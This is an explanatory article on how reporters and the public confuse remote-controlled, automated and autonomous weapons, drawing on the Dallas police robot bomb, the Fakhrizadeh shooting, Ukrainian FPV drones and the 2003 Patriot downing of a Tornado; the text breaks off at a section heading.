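# Public and press confusion between remote-controlled, automated and autonomous weapons

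## What remote control, automation and autonomy mean in a weapon

Armed machines differ in who or what decides to strike. A person steers and fires a remote-controlled (or teleoperated) weapon from a distance. An automated weapon carries out a set response to a defined trigger, such as an incoming missile on radar. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Newspapers and the public often use the same few words for all three, mainly "robot", "drone" and "AI", so a reader told that a robot has killed someone cannot tell whether the machine or an operator chose the victim. The difference affects who is held responsible for a wrongful death and which weapons a treaty would ban.

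Experts agree fairly well on what remote control is, but they disagree on where automation ends and autonomy begins.

### Two ways of drawing the line

Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) wrote *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* for the National Defense University, where the Pentagon educates senior officers. They complain that military briefings and plans conflate the words "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". They classify machines by how they work internally.

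Annett and colleagues call automated systems "automatic". An automatic system follows pre-programmed algorithms or a mechanical trigger to perform a specific function in response to a defined input. It cannot interpret context or adapt beyond its programming, so its behaviour is predictable, at least in the conditions its designers had in mind. Their examples are proximity fuses, mine triggers and, as a more complex case, automated missile-defence interceptors. A remote system needs a human operator to control it from a distance. It may contain automatic parts that steady an aircraft, follow a route or track a target, but it makes no targeting decisions of its own. An autonomous system can interpret its surroundings, evaluate conditions and choose actions towards a programmed goal, with no person in direct control at the moment of decision. It can also respond in ways that nobody explicitly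 programmed. Annett and colleagues treat machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data, as central to that ability.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons differently. In June 2026 it published *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, and in October a second set, *Frequently asked questions* (2026), on autonomous weapons alone. The June text defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can "select and apply force to targets without further human intervention". According to the ICRC, a person switches on the weapon, and its sensors then pick up heat, movement, shape, speed or some other signal. The system compares the signal with a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike.

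A weapon can be autonomous without interpreting anything in a rich sense. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons although they generally run on simple, rule-based software without AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also lists mines, rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, and active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming projectiles.

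A landmine is automatic under Annett and colleagues' definition but autonomous under the ICRC's, and the same is true of a ship's missile defences. In other cases the ICRC's definition is narrower. For example, a drone with learned software might find its own way round hills and jammers but hit only the truck that an officer picked before launch. It reads its surroundings and adapts, which is most of what Annett and colleagues require of an autonomous system. The ICRC would not class it as an autonomous weapon, because it does not count autonomy in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined.

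The ICRC is concerned with what the user of a weapon knows when activating it. It says the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. This applies to a mine as much as to a computerised weapon. Annett and colleagues are concerned with a commander who has to predict how a machine will behave when communications fail. Planners who call a system autonomous when it depends on a distant operator will overestimate how well it works wherever the enemy jams the radio. If they call it remotely operated when it can select targets itself, they will underestimate the chance that it attacks on its own. Annett and colleagues therefore advise describing a machine subsystem by subsystem instead of giving it a single label.

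Both lines are hard to place. Interpretation comes in degrees, and Annett and colleagues name no threshold. A ship's gun that uses radar returns to work out whether an object is fast, close and heading inward interprets a little, and a drone that tells a tank from a tractor interprets more. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article for the US Air Force's university press, has the same problem. Wyatt wants to separate truly autonomous weapons from "highly automated" ones, using the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can operate without human supervision, as an example in drawing that distinction. But he also argues that autonomy is a spectrum, to be judged function by function, and a spectrum has no natural dividing point.

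The ICRC's definition avoids this problem, but it is broad enough to cover both a buried mine and a drone with learned image recognition. The ICRC therefore singles out "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, whose users cannot foresee or explain what they will do. It considers such unpredictability more likely where the software is a non-deterministic form of AI. This subdivision reintroduces something close to the Annett distinction. A third definition, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the ICRC's wording but does not apply to mines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

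### The steps of an attack

The confusion arises partly because people give one label to a machine that does several jobs. An attack has at least six steps: moving to the area, searching for possible targets, selecting one, approving the strike, firing, and deciding whether to abort, which may be possible until the last moment. A person or a machine can do each step, in almost any combination.

In footage from Ukraine in 2024, shown in the military news site Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System*, software on a small attack drone outlines people on the screen in green. The crosshairs then move onto one of them, tracking begins, and that outline turns red. Militarnyi, which is Ukrainian, thought it likely that the software did the tracking while a person could lock on by hand, which would mean that the software searched for targets and a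 person selected one. In a missile-defence system, the machine can take over at a later point. In one arrangement that Annett and colleagues describe, an operator authorises the engagement and the system then runs the interception automatically.

Several people may share the human part of the work, so the phrase "the operator chose the target" often refers to a decision made by a small group. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a typical strike by one piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

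Some steps matter more than others in deciding whether a weapon is autonomous. An autopilot that flies between map points is ordinary equipment on both armed and unarmed aircraft. Wyatt calls selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking a target "critical functions", while the ICRC looks only at selecting the target and applying force. Many loose descriptions blur the difference between navigation and these functions. A manufacturer or reporter calls a drone autonomous because it navigates by itself, and the audience takes that to mean it chooses whom to hit.

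Military writers use three terms for the human role. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each strike. With a human "on the loop", the machine can act alone while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine needs no further human intervention. These terms don't indicate how sophisticated the machine is. A drone can have a human in the loop even if it uses machine learning, while a crude radar-guided gun can have a human on the loop.

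The Congressional Research Service classes "fire and forget" missiles as weapons with a human in the loop because a person identified the target, although nobody guides the missile after launch. A human in the loop has therefore approved the attack but may not be able to call it off. A human on the loop supervises the system and can intervene only if there is time. *Human vs machine*, a Cipher Brief account of practice in Ukraine, defends using this arrangement against mass drone attacks, because more people might die if a person had to approve every interception than if a supervised system fired within fractions of a second. That may well be right, but a supervisor with so little time can hardly veto an individual shot, even though they can switch the system off.

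One product can carry two of these labels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon acts autonomously depends on its engineering and on "the choice to let it do so".

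### One quadcopter in three modes

A single cheap aircraft can show how remote control, automation and autonomy differ. The example here is a quadcopter, a small craft with four rotors, that carries a camera, a radio and an explosive charge. Soldiers in Ukraine use large numbers of these craft as FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot flies by watching the picture from the onboard camera. Someone can use the same craft in three modes, or settings.

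| Mode | Who chose the target? | When? | Who could stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by a pilot | The pilot, or a commander directing the pilot | At any point up to impact | The pilot, while the radio link holds |
| Flown with terminal guidance | The operator, by marking it on the screen | Just before the last 100 to 1,000 metres | The operator, if the link holds and the system accepts an abort; otherwise nobody |
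| Sent to search an area alone | The machine, within an area and a type of target that people set | After launch, at a moment nobody fixed | A supervisor, if there is one with a working link; otherwise nobody |

A remote-controlled drone depends on its radio link. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most such drones crash or drift off course, according to CSIS. The pilot loses control of the drone, but it does not go on to look for another target.

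Terminal guidance, often called "last-mile" guidance, is a remedy for that weakness. The pilot flies to the area as before, finds a target on the screen and marks it. Software then tracks the marked object in the camera picture and steers towards it. Breaking Defense (2025), drawing on an interview with the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, reported that the AI can fly only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and only after a human has selected a target. At 100 kilometres an hour, that distance takes about four to 36 seconds. The idea is not unique to Ukraine. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability* compares it to the American Switchblade, a loitering munition (a flying weapon that circles during the search for a target, then dives on it and explodes) whose autopilot takes over for the final run.

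In this middle mode, the operator may be unable to stop the attack, and the drone may hit something the operator did not choose. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage, intercepted by Russian forces, of a Ukrainian drone that locks on and continues its attack after losing the signal. From then on, its operator could not have called it back. The drone also follows the operator's choice of target only if the software keeps tracking the right object, and the sensor maker FLIR acknowledges in *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* that performance depends strongly on how robust the tracking is. If the tracker slips from a lorry to the car beside it, the drone attacks a car that nobody chose. Even so, neither definition makes this an autonomous weapon. Under the ICRC's definition, it is locking on to a pre-defined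 target, and under Annett and colleagues' definition, it is most naturally a remote system with an automatic part.

In the third mode, people set an area and a kind of target and launch the drone, which then finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. He quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy on how it works: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such uses appear to be uncommon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that AI in Ukrainian systems improved single functions and typically did not find, select and engage targets by itself. The Cipher Brief also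 calls full autonomy rare.

If a drone in this third mode follows a crude rule and dives on anything hotter than a set temperature, Annett and colleagues would have to call it automatic. If it instead uses a learned model to assess sensor data and adapt its search, they would call it autonomous. The ICRC would call it autonomous in both cases. The last row of the table is also the same for both. People choose an area and a target type, the drone selects the particular target after launch, and whether anyone can intervene depends on a radio link.

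Readers can ask of any report of an armed machine who chose the target, when, and who could stop the strike, without first settling what "autonomous" means. The answers also show differences that the labels don't. Whoever lays a landmine chooses its location but not its victim, perhaps years before it explodes, and usually nobody can stop the explosion. A ship's anti-missile gun also picks its own target, but the crew has switched it on against a narrow class of objects, and the ICRC notes that users of such systems can intervene and cancel an attack. People have much less control over the mine, even though it is a much simpler machine.

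### Why the mode is hard to see from outside

A quadcopter diving on a vehicle looks the same to a bystander, or to anyone who later watches a video of it, whether it is remote-controlled, automated or autonomous. The airframe is little help in telling the three apart, because the FPV drone has become a universal platform. As a speaker explained in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a unit can add AI functions to an FPV drone by attaching a module that is sometimes just a camera and a chip.

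Even the module may not show how autonomous a weapon is. FLIR advertises a single set of hardware for both missions in which a pilot hands over to the software and "fully autonomous missions", so the difference lies in the software and settings. Sometimes the only difference is an order. An Altius under an order to wait for approval could be identical to one without that order.

Wreckage can still help show whether a weapon selected its own target. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and outside experts examined the remains, found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer chip, and concluded that people had sent the drone towards the area while its onboard AI selected the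 object to attack. The chip is good evidence of what the drone could do, but to know what it did on that flight, an investigator would also want the software and its settings, a record of the radio link, or the orders its crew received. The force that launched the drone usually holds most of those and has reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

### Two different things called confusion

People who complain of "confusion" about these weapons may mean either of two things. The first is a factual error, such as a report that a drone chose its own target when a pilot was steering it the whole way, or that a person was in control when nobody was. Evidence can correct such an error. When the evidence is missing, a writer who states as fact that a person was or wasn't in control claims more than they know. That is also a factual failing, even if the guess later turns out to be right.

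The second is a dispute over definitions, which more evidence does not settle. Annett and colleagues and the ICRC could inspect the same ship's gun and its code, agree on every detail of how it works, and still differ over whether it is autonomous, without either being misinformed. One can tell the two apart by imagining that both parties have full answers to the three questions. If they would still disagree, the dispute is over the meaning of a word; otherwise, one of them had a fact wrong. The meaning may still matter a good deal once a law or treaty depends on it.

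Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. The ICRC writes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, such as warships' missile defences. CSIS writes in one passage of *Defining Autonomy* that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", and in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two passages can be reconciled, because the first refers to a machine that takes a goal and works out everything else, from its route to its manner of attack, which is a higher bar than selecting and striking a target. But CSIS does not explain the shift, so two journalists could each quote the paper accurately and leave their readers with opposite beliefs about whether autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine.

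## Two killings by remote control: Dallas in 2016 and Absard in 2020

In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. In November 2020, Israeli agents killed an Iranian scientist near the town of Absard with a remote-controlled machine gun. Each time, a person gave the command to detonate or fire. Reporters called both machines "killer robots", and a digest of AI policy writing later described the gun as an autonomous weapon. Neither machine is autonomous under the ICRC's definition or that of Annett and colleagues, so calling either one autonomous is a factual error.

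### How the Dallas police used the robot

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on officers at a protest against police shootings. He killed five and took cover in an El Centro College building. Early reports placed him in a parking garage, and Fortune (2023) still did. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) put him on the college's second floor. According to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, a 44-foot (about 13-metre) hallway separated him from the police negotiators.

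The police chief, David Brown, told his SWAT (special weapons and tactics) team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in the line of fire. About 15 minutes later, they came back and proposed the robot. "I approved it," Brown said afterwards, in remarks that Government Technology published. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) covers a news conference at which he said he had asked the team how much explosive they were using, told them "Don't bring the building down", and given no other guidance.

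The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, a 790-pound (360 kg) machine with a camera, a two-way audio link and a long arm. Bomb squads use it to inspect and destroy suspicious packages. Atherton's *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* explains that an operator drives it over a fibre-optic cable, a wire or a radio link. The Dallas police seem never to have planned to use it as a weapon. *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports that MuckRock requested all the department's training material on the robot and received a seven-slide presentation from 2003 that did not mention attacking people.

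Officers fixed a pound (about 450 grams) of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm and drove the robot down the hallway. It hummed as it moved, so the negotiator kept Johnson distracted, Brown said in remarks quoted by the Dallas Observer. SWAT team members later said they had told Johnson the robot was bringing him a phone, according to iNFOnews. The officers stopped the robot on the far side of a brick wall from Johnson. Their first attempt to set off the charge, through a detonating cord, failed, so they pressed a backup remote detonator. The explosion killed Johnson.

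Several people shared the decision. The team proposed the method and built the bomb, Brown approved the plan, and officers drove the robot and detonated the bomb. They had chosen Johnson as the target before the robot moved, and they could have called off the attack at any point before the detonation.

### The headlines and the corrections

*Killer robot used by Dallas police opens ethical debate* (Liedtke and Fowler, 2016), published by the Associated Press two days after the shooting, described the growing police use of "remote and semi-autonomous devices" without telling readers which kind this was. The Herald also used the phrase in its headline, *Police used killer robot to take out Dallas sniper*, and The Intercept (2016) headlined its report with an "improvised killer robot". The Intercept's article described a bomb-disposal machine with an explosive attached and included a robot supplier's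 explanation that such machines work remotely, so anyone who read past the headline could work out that a person had controlled the robot.

Other reporters made this clear on 8 July, within hours of the killing. Fortune talked to Arthur Holland Michel of Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, who thought the police had used either an Andros or a smaller machine called a MARCbot. It reported that neither was autonomous and that a person had to direct both. *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (Halcli and Frazee, 2016) quoted Pete Blair, who ran a police training centre at Texas State University, as saying that "a robot is not an autonomous unit". Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* said the police's term "bomb robot" was probably shorthand for a remotely controlled robot. Snopes' *Dallas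 Shooting Suspect Killed by Bomb Robot* (2016), a collection of the day's coverage, includes a passage from Vice making the same point.

The police did not confirm the robot's model until 11 July. These writers could be confident before then that it was remote-controlled, because bomb squads had no other kind and, as Fortune explained, the robots of 2016 could not find their own way through an unfamiliar building. The same reasoning does not work for today's FPV drones, which look the same in every control mode.

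Specialists on autonomous weapons also rejected the label "killer robot" for the Dallas robot. In Connecticut Public's *Robot Used By Dallas Police To Kill Gunman Sparks Debate*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reserved the term for something "more autonomous" that could act "without human supervision". Howard Chizeck, an engineer at the University of Washington, classed it as a "telerobot", along with military drones and surgical robots.

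In Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, thought the Dallas killing took the world no closer to killer robots than remotely piloted Predator drones had, because a human was "still very much in the loop". He also warned that replacing that human with a computer was "only a small step". In July 2016 the step was larger than he made it sound. Software would have had to find a way through the college and tell an armed man from a frightened student, and Fortune's account of what robots could do then suggests that it would have failed to find its way.

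The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, described the machine accurately, though it might have gained the most attention by leaving the phrase uncorrected. James Madison University's *Explosives Used on US Police Robot to Kill* (2016) reproduces the start of the coalition's July statement, which refers to a "remotely-controlled bomb disposal robot". The coalition's review of the year, *Moving forward in 2016*, uses almost the same words. It also cites a UN report from February 2016, in which two special rapporteurs proposed that police using advanced technology should always "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". The Dallas officers did remain in control in that sense.

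Scherer (2016), in *Op-ed*, a piece for the Future of Life Institute, complained that the media had generally "glossed over" what kind of robot the Dallas police had used. His example was a headline from the broadcaster NPR, "In An Apparent First, Police Used A Robot To Kill". The complaint fits the headlines better than many of the articles under them, but people who saw only the headlines would not have learned from them what kind of robot it was.

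### The decision to use a bomb

Someone who pictures a machine killing on its own will want to know whether it picked the right person. In Dallas, nobody doubted that Johnson was the gunman. The open questions for Brown and his officers were whether they needed to kill him at that moment and whether they should have used a bomb.

Atherton thought the bomb mattered more than the robot. He pointed out that American police carry many lethal weapons, but not explosives meant to kill people. He recalled that in 1985 police in Philadelphia dropped two small bombs from a helicopter on the house of a radical group called MOVE. The fire destroyed that house and 65 others. In Dallas the blast killed only Johnson, but DW reported that two students had hidden in the building throughout the standoff, too afraid to come out. Brown's brief guidance on the size of the charge therefore seems inadequate.

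Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked in Stanford CIS's *DALLAS* why the robot could not have carried tear gas. Brown publicly argued that Johnson was behind a brick wall, that officers could not get a shot at him without exposing themselves, and that he was telling negotiators he wanted to kill more officers. This explains why nobody stormed the hallway, but not why gas would have failed. Gas is also dangerous, however. Halcli and Frazee mention a 2011 case in Tennessee in which police used a robot to fire tear-gas canisters at a mobile home, which then burned to the ground.

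Several experts saw nothing legally special about the robot. The criminologist David Klinger told Scientific American, "The law doesn't discriminate among sorts of delivery systems for deadly force." He argued that if officers could lawfully have shot Johnson, they could lawfully have blown him up. Scherer compared the command to detonate with a sniper pulling a trigger, and thought liability was the same as if the operator had placed the bomb by hand. Blair held the officer responsible for the shot and the commander responsible for the order.

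Prosecutors in Dallas must take every police shooting to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. In January 2018 the grand jury declined to charge the officers. The Associated Press and other outlets had earlier asked for records, including transcripts of the negotiations, but officials had refused because the investigation was still open. After the grand jury's decision, CBS News reported that little more was known about why the police had used the robot. It was clear who was responsible, but outsiders had few means of judging whether Brown had made a good decision.

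The alarm in the headlines had a basis. Peter Singer, a specialist in military robotics at the New America Foundation, knew of no earlier case in which American police had killed with a robot, although soldiers in Iraq had improvised something similar. Red Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that remote control was no different from pulling a trigger or throwing a grenade. He was right that a person still makes the decision, but Brown's officers had no safe shot, and the robot let them kill without risking an officer's life.

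An expert quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* expected force to become easier to use the further officers were from its consequences. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), feared that police would overuse armed robots as the machines became cheaper and more common. American courts ask whether an officer's use of force was "objectively reasonable", and Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, wondered whether that judgement is the same when the officer is nowhere near the suspect. Scherer also feared overuse but saw a benefit, because officers who feel in danger sometimes panic and shoot when they shouldn't, and an officer in a safe room has no such reason to fire.

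In 2023 Fortune reported that Dallas was still the only known case of American police killing a suspect with an officer-controlled robot. This gives some support to the experts who told the Congressional Research Service that such uses would be rare, though they may be rare partly because cities objected when their police asked for the option.

### San Francisco's vote

In 2022, San Francisco's police sought permission to use robots for lethal force. Townhall (2022), a conservative news site, reported on a draft policy that would allow this in "extreme circumstances". In nearby Oakland, a proposal to equip police robots with shotgun rounds had already failed. Allison Maxie, a spokesperson for the San Francisco police, responded that the department owned no robots fitted out for lethal force and had no plans to put firearms on any. The department was considering robots carrying explosives,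 the method used in Dallas. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy on 29 November 2022. A week later, after public protest, it reversed the decision and barred the lethal use of robots while a committee reconsidered the policy.

The phrase "killer robots" was common in this debate, although the proposal left the decision to kill with police officers. Some who used it may have imagined machines acting alone, while others meant robots that police use to kill. Fight for the Future's *Ban Weaponized Robots*, a campaign page that credits activists in San Francisco and Los Angeles with stalling such plans, uses the phrase for armed robots in general. Stanley's title did the same in 2016, for an article about a machine with a human operator. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, uses it for fully autonomous weapons.

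What a city would have to change depends on what its residents fear. A rule that an officer must approve every use should satisfy a resident who fears that a robot will decide whom to kill. It wouldn't help someone who fears that officers will kill more readily from a safe distance, because officers would be making the decision anyway. That person needs a ban, or strict limits on when police may kill remotely. A council that hears only "no killer robots" can't tell which of these rules its voters want.

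### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's military nuclear programme, was shot on 27 November 2020 as he drove towards Absard, east of Tehran. IFLScience later reported that some early accounts from Iran described a gun battle between Israeli assassins and his bodyguards, while others blamed a "remote-controlled weapon" or a "killer robot".

Within about ten days, Ali Fadavi, a senior officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, described a machine gun controlled by satellite and equipped with artificial intelligence. He said it had focused on Fakhrizadeh's face and spared his wife, who was a few inches away. Many people took this as an excuse for a security failure. His account also suggested that the software had picked Fakhrizadeh out.

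The fullest account came in September 2021 from The New York Times, whose reporters had interviewed American, Israeli and Iranian officials. The headline was "The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine" (Patja, Wittes and Bergman, 2021, *Ronen Bergman on the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine*). According to the Iran Times (2021), the investigation confirmed most of Iran's eventual account. *Distance Killing*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the investigation as finding that Israeli agents smuggled a machine gun and a robotic control system into Iran piece by piece. They assembled the weapon in secret, mounted it on a pickup truck fitted with cameras, and parked the truck by the road. A trained shooter sat at a video screen in Israel and fired 15 bullets.

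CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the software corrected for a delay of more than a second and a half. The distance caused this delay, since the camera's picture took time to reach Israel and the shooter's command took time to travel back. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres in 1.5 seconds, so without a correction for that movement, a shot aimed at the car on the screen would have missed.

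Recoil was a second problem. Each shot shook the gun and the truck beneath it, which threw off the aim of the next. A shooter holding a rifle feels this and corrects at once, but an operator in Israel would have seen the movement after a delay, and the correction would have taken more time to reach the gun. Software at the site could compensate between shots.

The shooter did the rest, recognising Fakhrizadeh on the screen, choosing when to fire and, by the newspaper's account, adjusting the aim after a first burst and firing again. Futurism reported as fact that facial recognition also helped ensure the gun hit only the scientist. Even if it did, a person watching him already knew he was the target and decided to shoot.

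According to the investigation relayed in *Was AI used to assassinate Iranian nuclear mastermind?* (Bar, 2021), Israel had wanted Fakhrizadeh dead for 14 years, so people had chosen the target long before the gun reached Iran. The shooter could hold fire at any point, though a command to stop mid-burst would have arrived late. In Annett and colleagues' terms, the weapon was a remote system with automatic parts. The shooter kept more control than a drone pilot who hands over to terminal guidance and then loses the radio link.

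### From "AI-assisted" to "autonomous"

Most outlets that retold the investigation in September 2021 mentioned the shooter. Bar wrote of a "killer robot" that a sniper controlled remotely, and the headline of Iran International's *New York Times* (2021) called the killer robot "remotely controlled". But the wording was already becoming less precise. The Iran Times wrote of an "automated" machine gun, then two paragraphs later described the skilled assassin who operated it. *Distance Killing* described a remote sniper using "an automated system". Both phrases are defensible, since parts of the gun's aiming were automated, but a reader could easily think the decision to fire was automated too.

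The gun later appeared in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, in which the defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn considers which treaties might serve as models for limiting such weapons. He gives both the case against them and the military case for them, including that AI can improve aim and so spare bystanders. His example is that Israel "reportedly used an artificial intelligence-assisted machine gun" to kill the scientist without hitting his wife. He never calls the gun autonomous, but he places it among the arguments for autonomous weapons without adding that a person fired it, so a hurried reader could conclude that it was autonomous.

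In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2022), the institute's founder, Abhishek Gupta, gives a one-page summary of the Brookings article. It opens with "the recent utilization of an autonomous weapon by Israel" to kill Iran's top nuclear scientist. Gupta dropped the article's "reportedly" and changed "artificial intelligence-assisted" to "autonomous". In the same sentence he refers to an "automated" drone in Libya, although that was the weapon Kallenborn thought might really have attacked people autonomously.

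The gun also came to be used in a different argument. Kallenborn used it to show why armed forces value AI, because it had hit one person and missed another. Gupta cited it as one of two events giving new urgency to the debate about autonomous weapons, then argued for regulating them through treaties. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not prevent another killing like the one at Absard, because a person chose the target and fired the gun.

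### Why the Dallas correction came sooner

Within hours of the Dallas killing, on the morning of 8 July, Brown told reporters that his officers had used "our bomb robot". The robot was an ordinary commercial product, and journalists could phone companies that made similar ones. After the Absard killing, Israel's agents gave no such briefing. Iranian accounts contradicted each other, and The New York Times did not publish its reconstruction until nearly ten months later.

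That delay explains the confusion in 2020, but Gupta was writing after the newspaper had described the shooter in detail, so the AI in the gun probably explains his mistake better. Reporters could describe the Dallas robot without discussing AI, and could correct the misunderstanding by adding that an officer had driven it. At Absard, Israel did use AI to kill a man. To prevent the wrong inference, a writer had to explain what the AI did, which takes a few sentences about signal delay and recoil. A short summary of a long article about something else has little room for them.

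Reporters covered the Dallas killing because it was novel, so they called roboticists and lawyers to ask what sort of machine it was, and often printed the answer in the same article as the alarming phrase. In the Brookings article, the gun was a passing example in an argument about treaties, so whoever condensed that argument had little reason to look up the gun.

Gupta's summary is a single case, so it cannot show how common the mistake became. Most of the accounts from September 2021 correctly reported that a person fired the gun remotely. This accurate version was already available when the gun was called an "autonomous weapon" in print, whereas in Dallas the misleading headlines and the correction appeared almost together.

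## Three failures: the Patriot missile, the Lohatla gun and the SWORDS robot

The machines in Dallas and at Absard did what their operators commanded, but other weapons have killed or alarmed people on their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a training ground at Lohatla in South Africa. In 2008 several websites reported that SWORDS, an armed American robot, had turned its gun on soldiers on its own side in Iraq. Of the three failures, only the Patriot's had much to do with automation, although journalists wrote of robots running amok at Lohatla and in Iraq.

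### How a Patriot battery identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a screen. It can shoot at both aircraft and missiles, but according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the Patriots in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft. Their job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

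The radar picks up an object and follows it, producing a "track". A computer compares the track's speed, height and path with criteria that programmers have stored for each kind of threat. The battery also sends out an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The lack of an answer counts towards a hostile classification. The computer then assigns the track to a class and puts the matching symbol on the crew's screen.

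In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must then order the launch, so the crew is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system launches by itself unless somebody stops it, so the crew is "on the loop". In *Army of None*, Scharre calls defensive weapons that fire under this kind of supervision "supervised autonomous weapons", and counted more than thirty countries that had them. Even in semi-automatic mode, the crew judges a symbol that the computer has chosen, because nobody in the control station can see the object itself.

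### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, instantly killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the accident. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery's IFF signal got no answer, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired.

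A human was therefore in the loop, and the battery was not acting as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The crew could have held fire, and the board thought the computer would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

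The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a fuller picture of the airspace.

The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. Programmers had written the criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

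The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit instruments did not necessarily warn of such a failure. The encrypted IFF mode had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the mission. The battery had never loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had no power, but the board counted their absence among the factors that made the accident more likely. It also criticised planners for setting return routes without considering where the Patriots were.

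The board listed eight contributory factors and did not rank them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that a US Central Command inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement.

The British board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among its eight factors. It meant that the battery was working without a proper link to headquarters, not that it was choosing its own targets. FlightGlobal wrote that the system was "operating in autonomous mode" because of the missing communications equipment. That is accurate in the military sense, but someone who knew the word "autonomous" only from debates about killer robots could easily conclude that nobody had approved the launch.

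### The F/A-18 and the case for more human control

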